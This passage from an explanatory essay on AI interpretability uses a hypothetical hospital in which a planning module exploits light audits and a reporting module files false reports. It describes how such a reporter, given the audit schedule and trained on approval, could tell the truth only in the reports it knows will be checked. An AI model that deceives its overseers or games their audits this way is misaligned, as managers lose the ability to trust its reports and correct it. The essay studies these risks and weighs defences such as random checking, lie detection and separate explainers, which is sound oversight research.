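| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings. Their results support a more limited claim, since the earlier version of Llama did just as well. The explainer seems to benefit from representing information in much the same way as the model it explains. The researchers also give the explainer the feature, so it doesn't have to find anything in its own activity. This is encouraging for the hospital, since an explainer could work from a recording of an encapsulated planner's activations. The researchers also trained explainers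 to predict whether removing part of an input, such as a hint, would change a model's answer, which is much the same prediction the managers need about audit rates.

### Letting the reporter read the planner

Giving the reporter access to the planner's activations could help correct false reports, since the reporter could then learn to write that the planner ordered gloves because auditing was light. But this access would also add the planner's preference and the audit rates to the reporter's existing model of the managers, giving one module everything that selective lying requires.

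How it used this information would depend on its training. The reporter that filed 40 false reports a day had no information about which reports would be checked, so if the managers compared 10 per cent of all reports with the planner's records, they would find about four false ones a day. If the reporter had access to the planner and the checking schedule, and was trained on the managers' approval, it could learn to tell the truth in the reports they were going to check and go on blaming price in the other 36 or so. There would be fewer false reports, but the managers would find none of them. They could prevent this by choosing which reports to check at random, after the reporter has written them.

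Access to the real reason helps even if the reporter lies, because that reason is then among its activations while it writes a false one, which gives a lie detector something to detect. It is uncertain whether this advantage would last. Lindsey suggests, speculatively, that better introspection might help models deceive, and found that models can strengthen or weaken a concept in their activations on request. Their control is currently poor, though. Models told to ignore a concept while copying a sentence still represented it more strongly than when it was not mentioned.

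A safer arrangement would give a separate explainer access to the planner's activations. The explainer would produce a weighted list of factors, which the managers would get alongside the reporter's prose. It would have no information about who reads the list or when they check it, and the engineers would train it on interventions without rewarding it for approval. In the glove example, the list would put most of the weight on audit rates while the prose mentioned only price, and any manager could see the difference.

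The choice of explainer involves a trade-off. Li and colleagues got their best descriptions from close relatives of the model they were explaining. If the planner is a language model, a close relative may have learned a lot about people, including what managers like to read. Small probes would lack this knowledge and could do little except report a list of numbers. But that list would leave out audit rates too if nobody had thought to train a probe for them.
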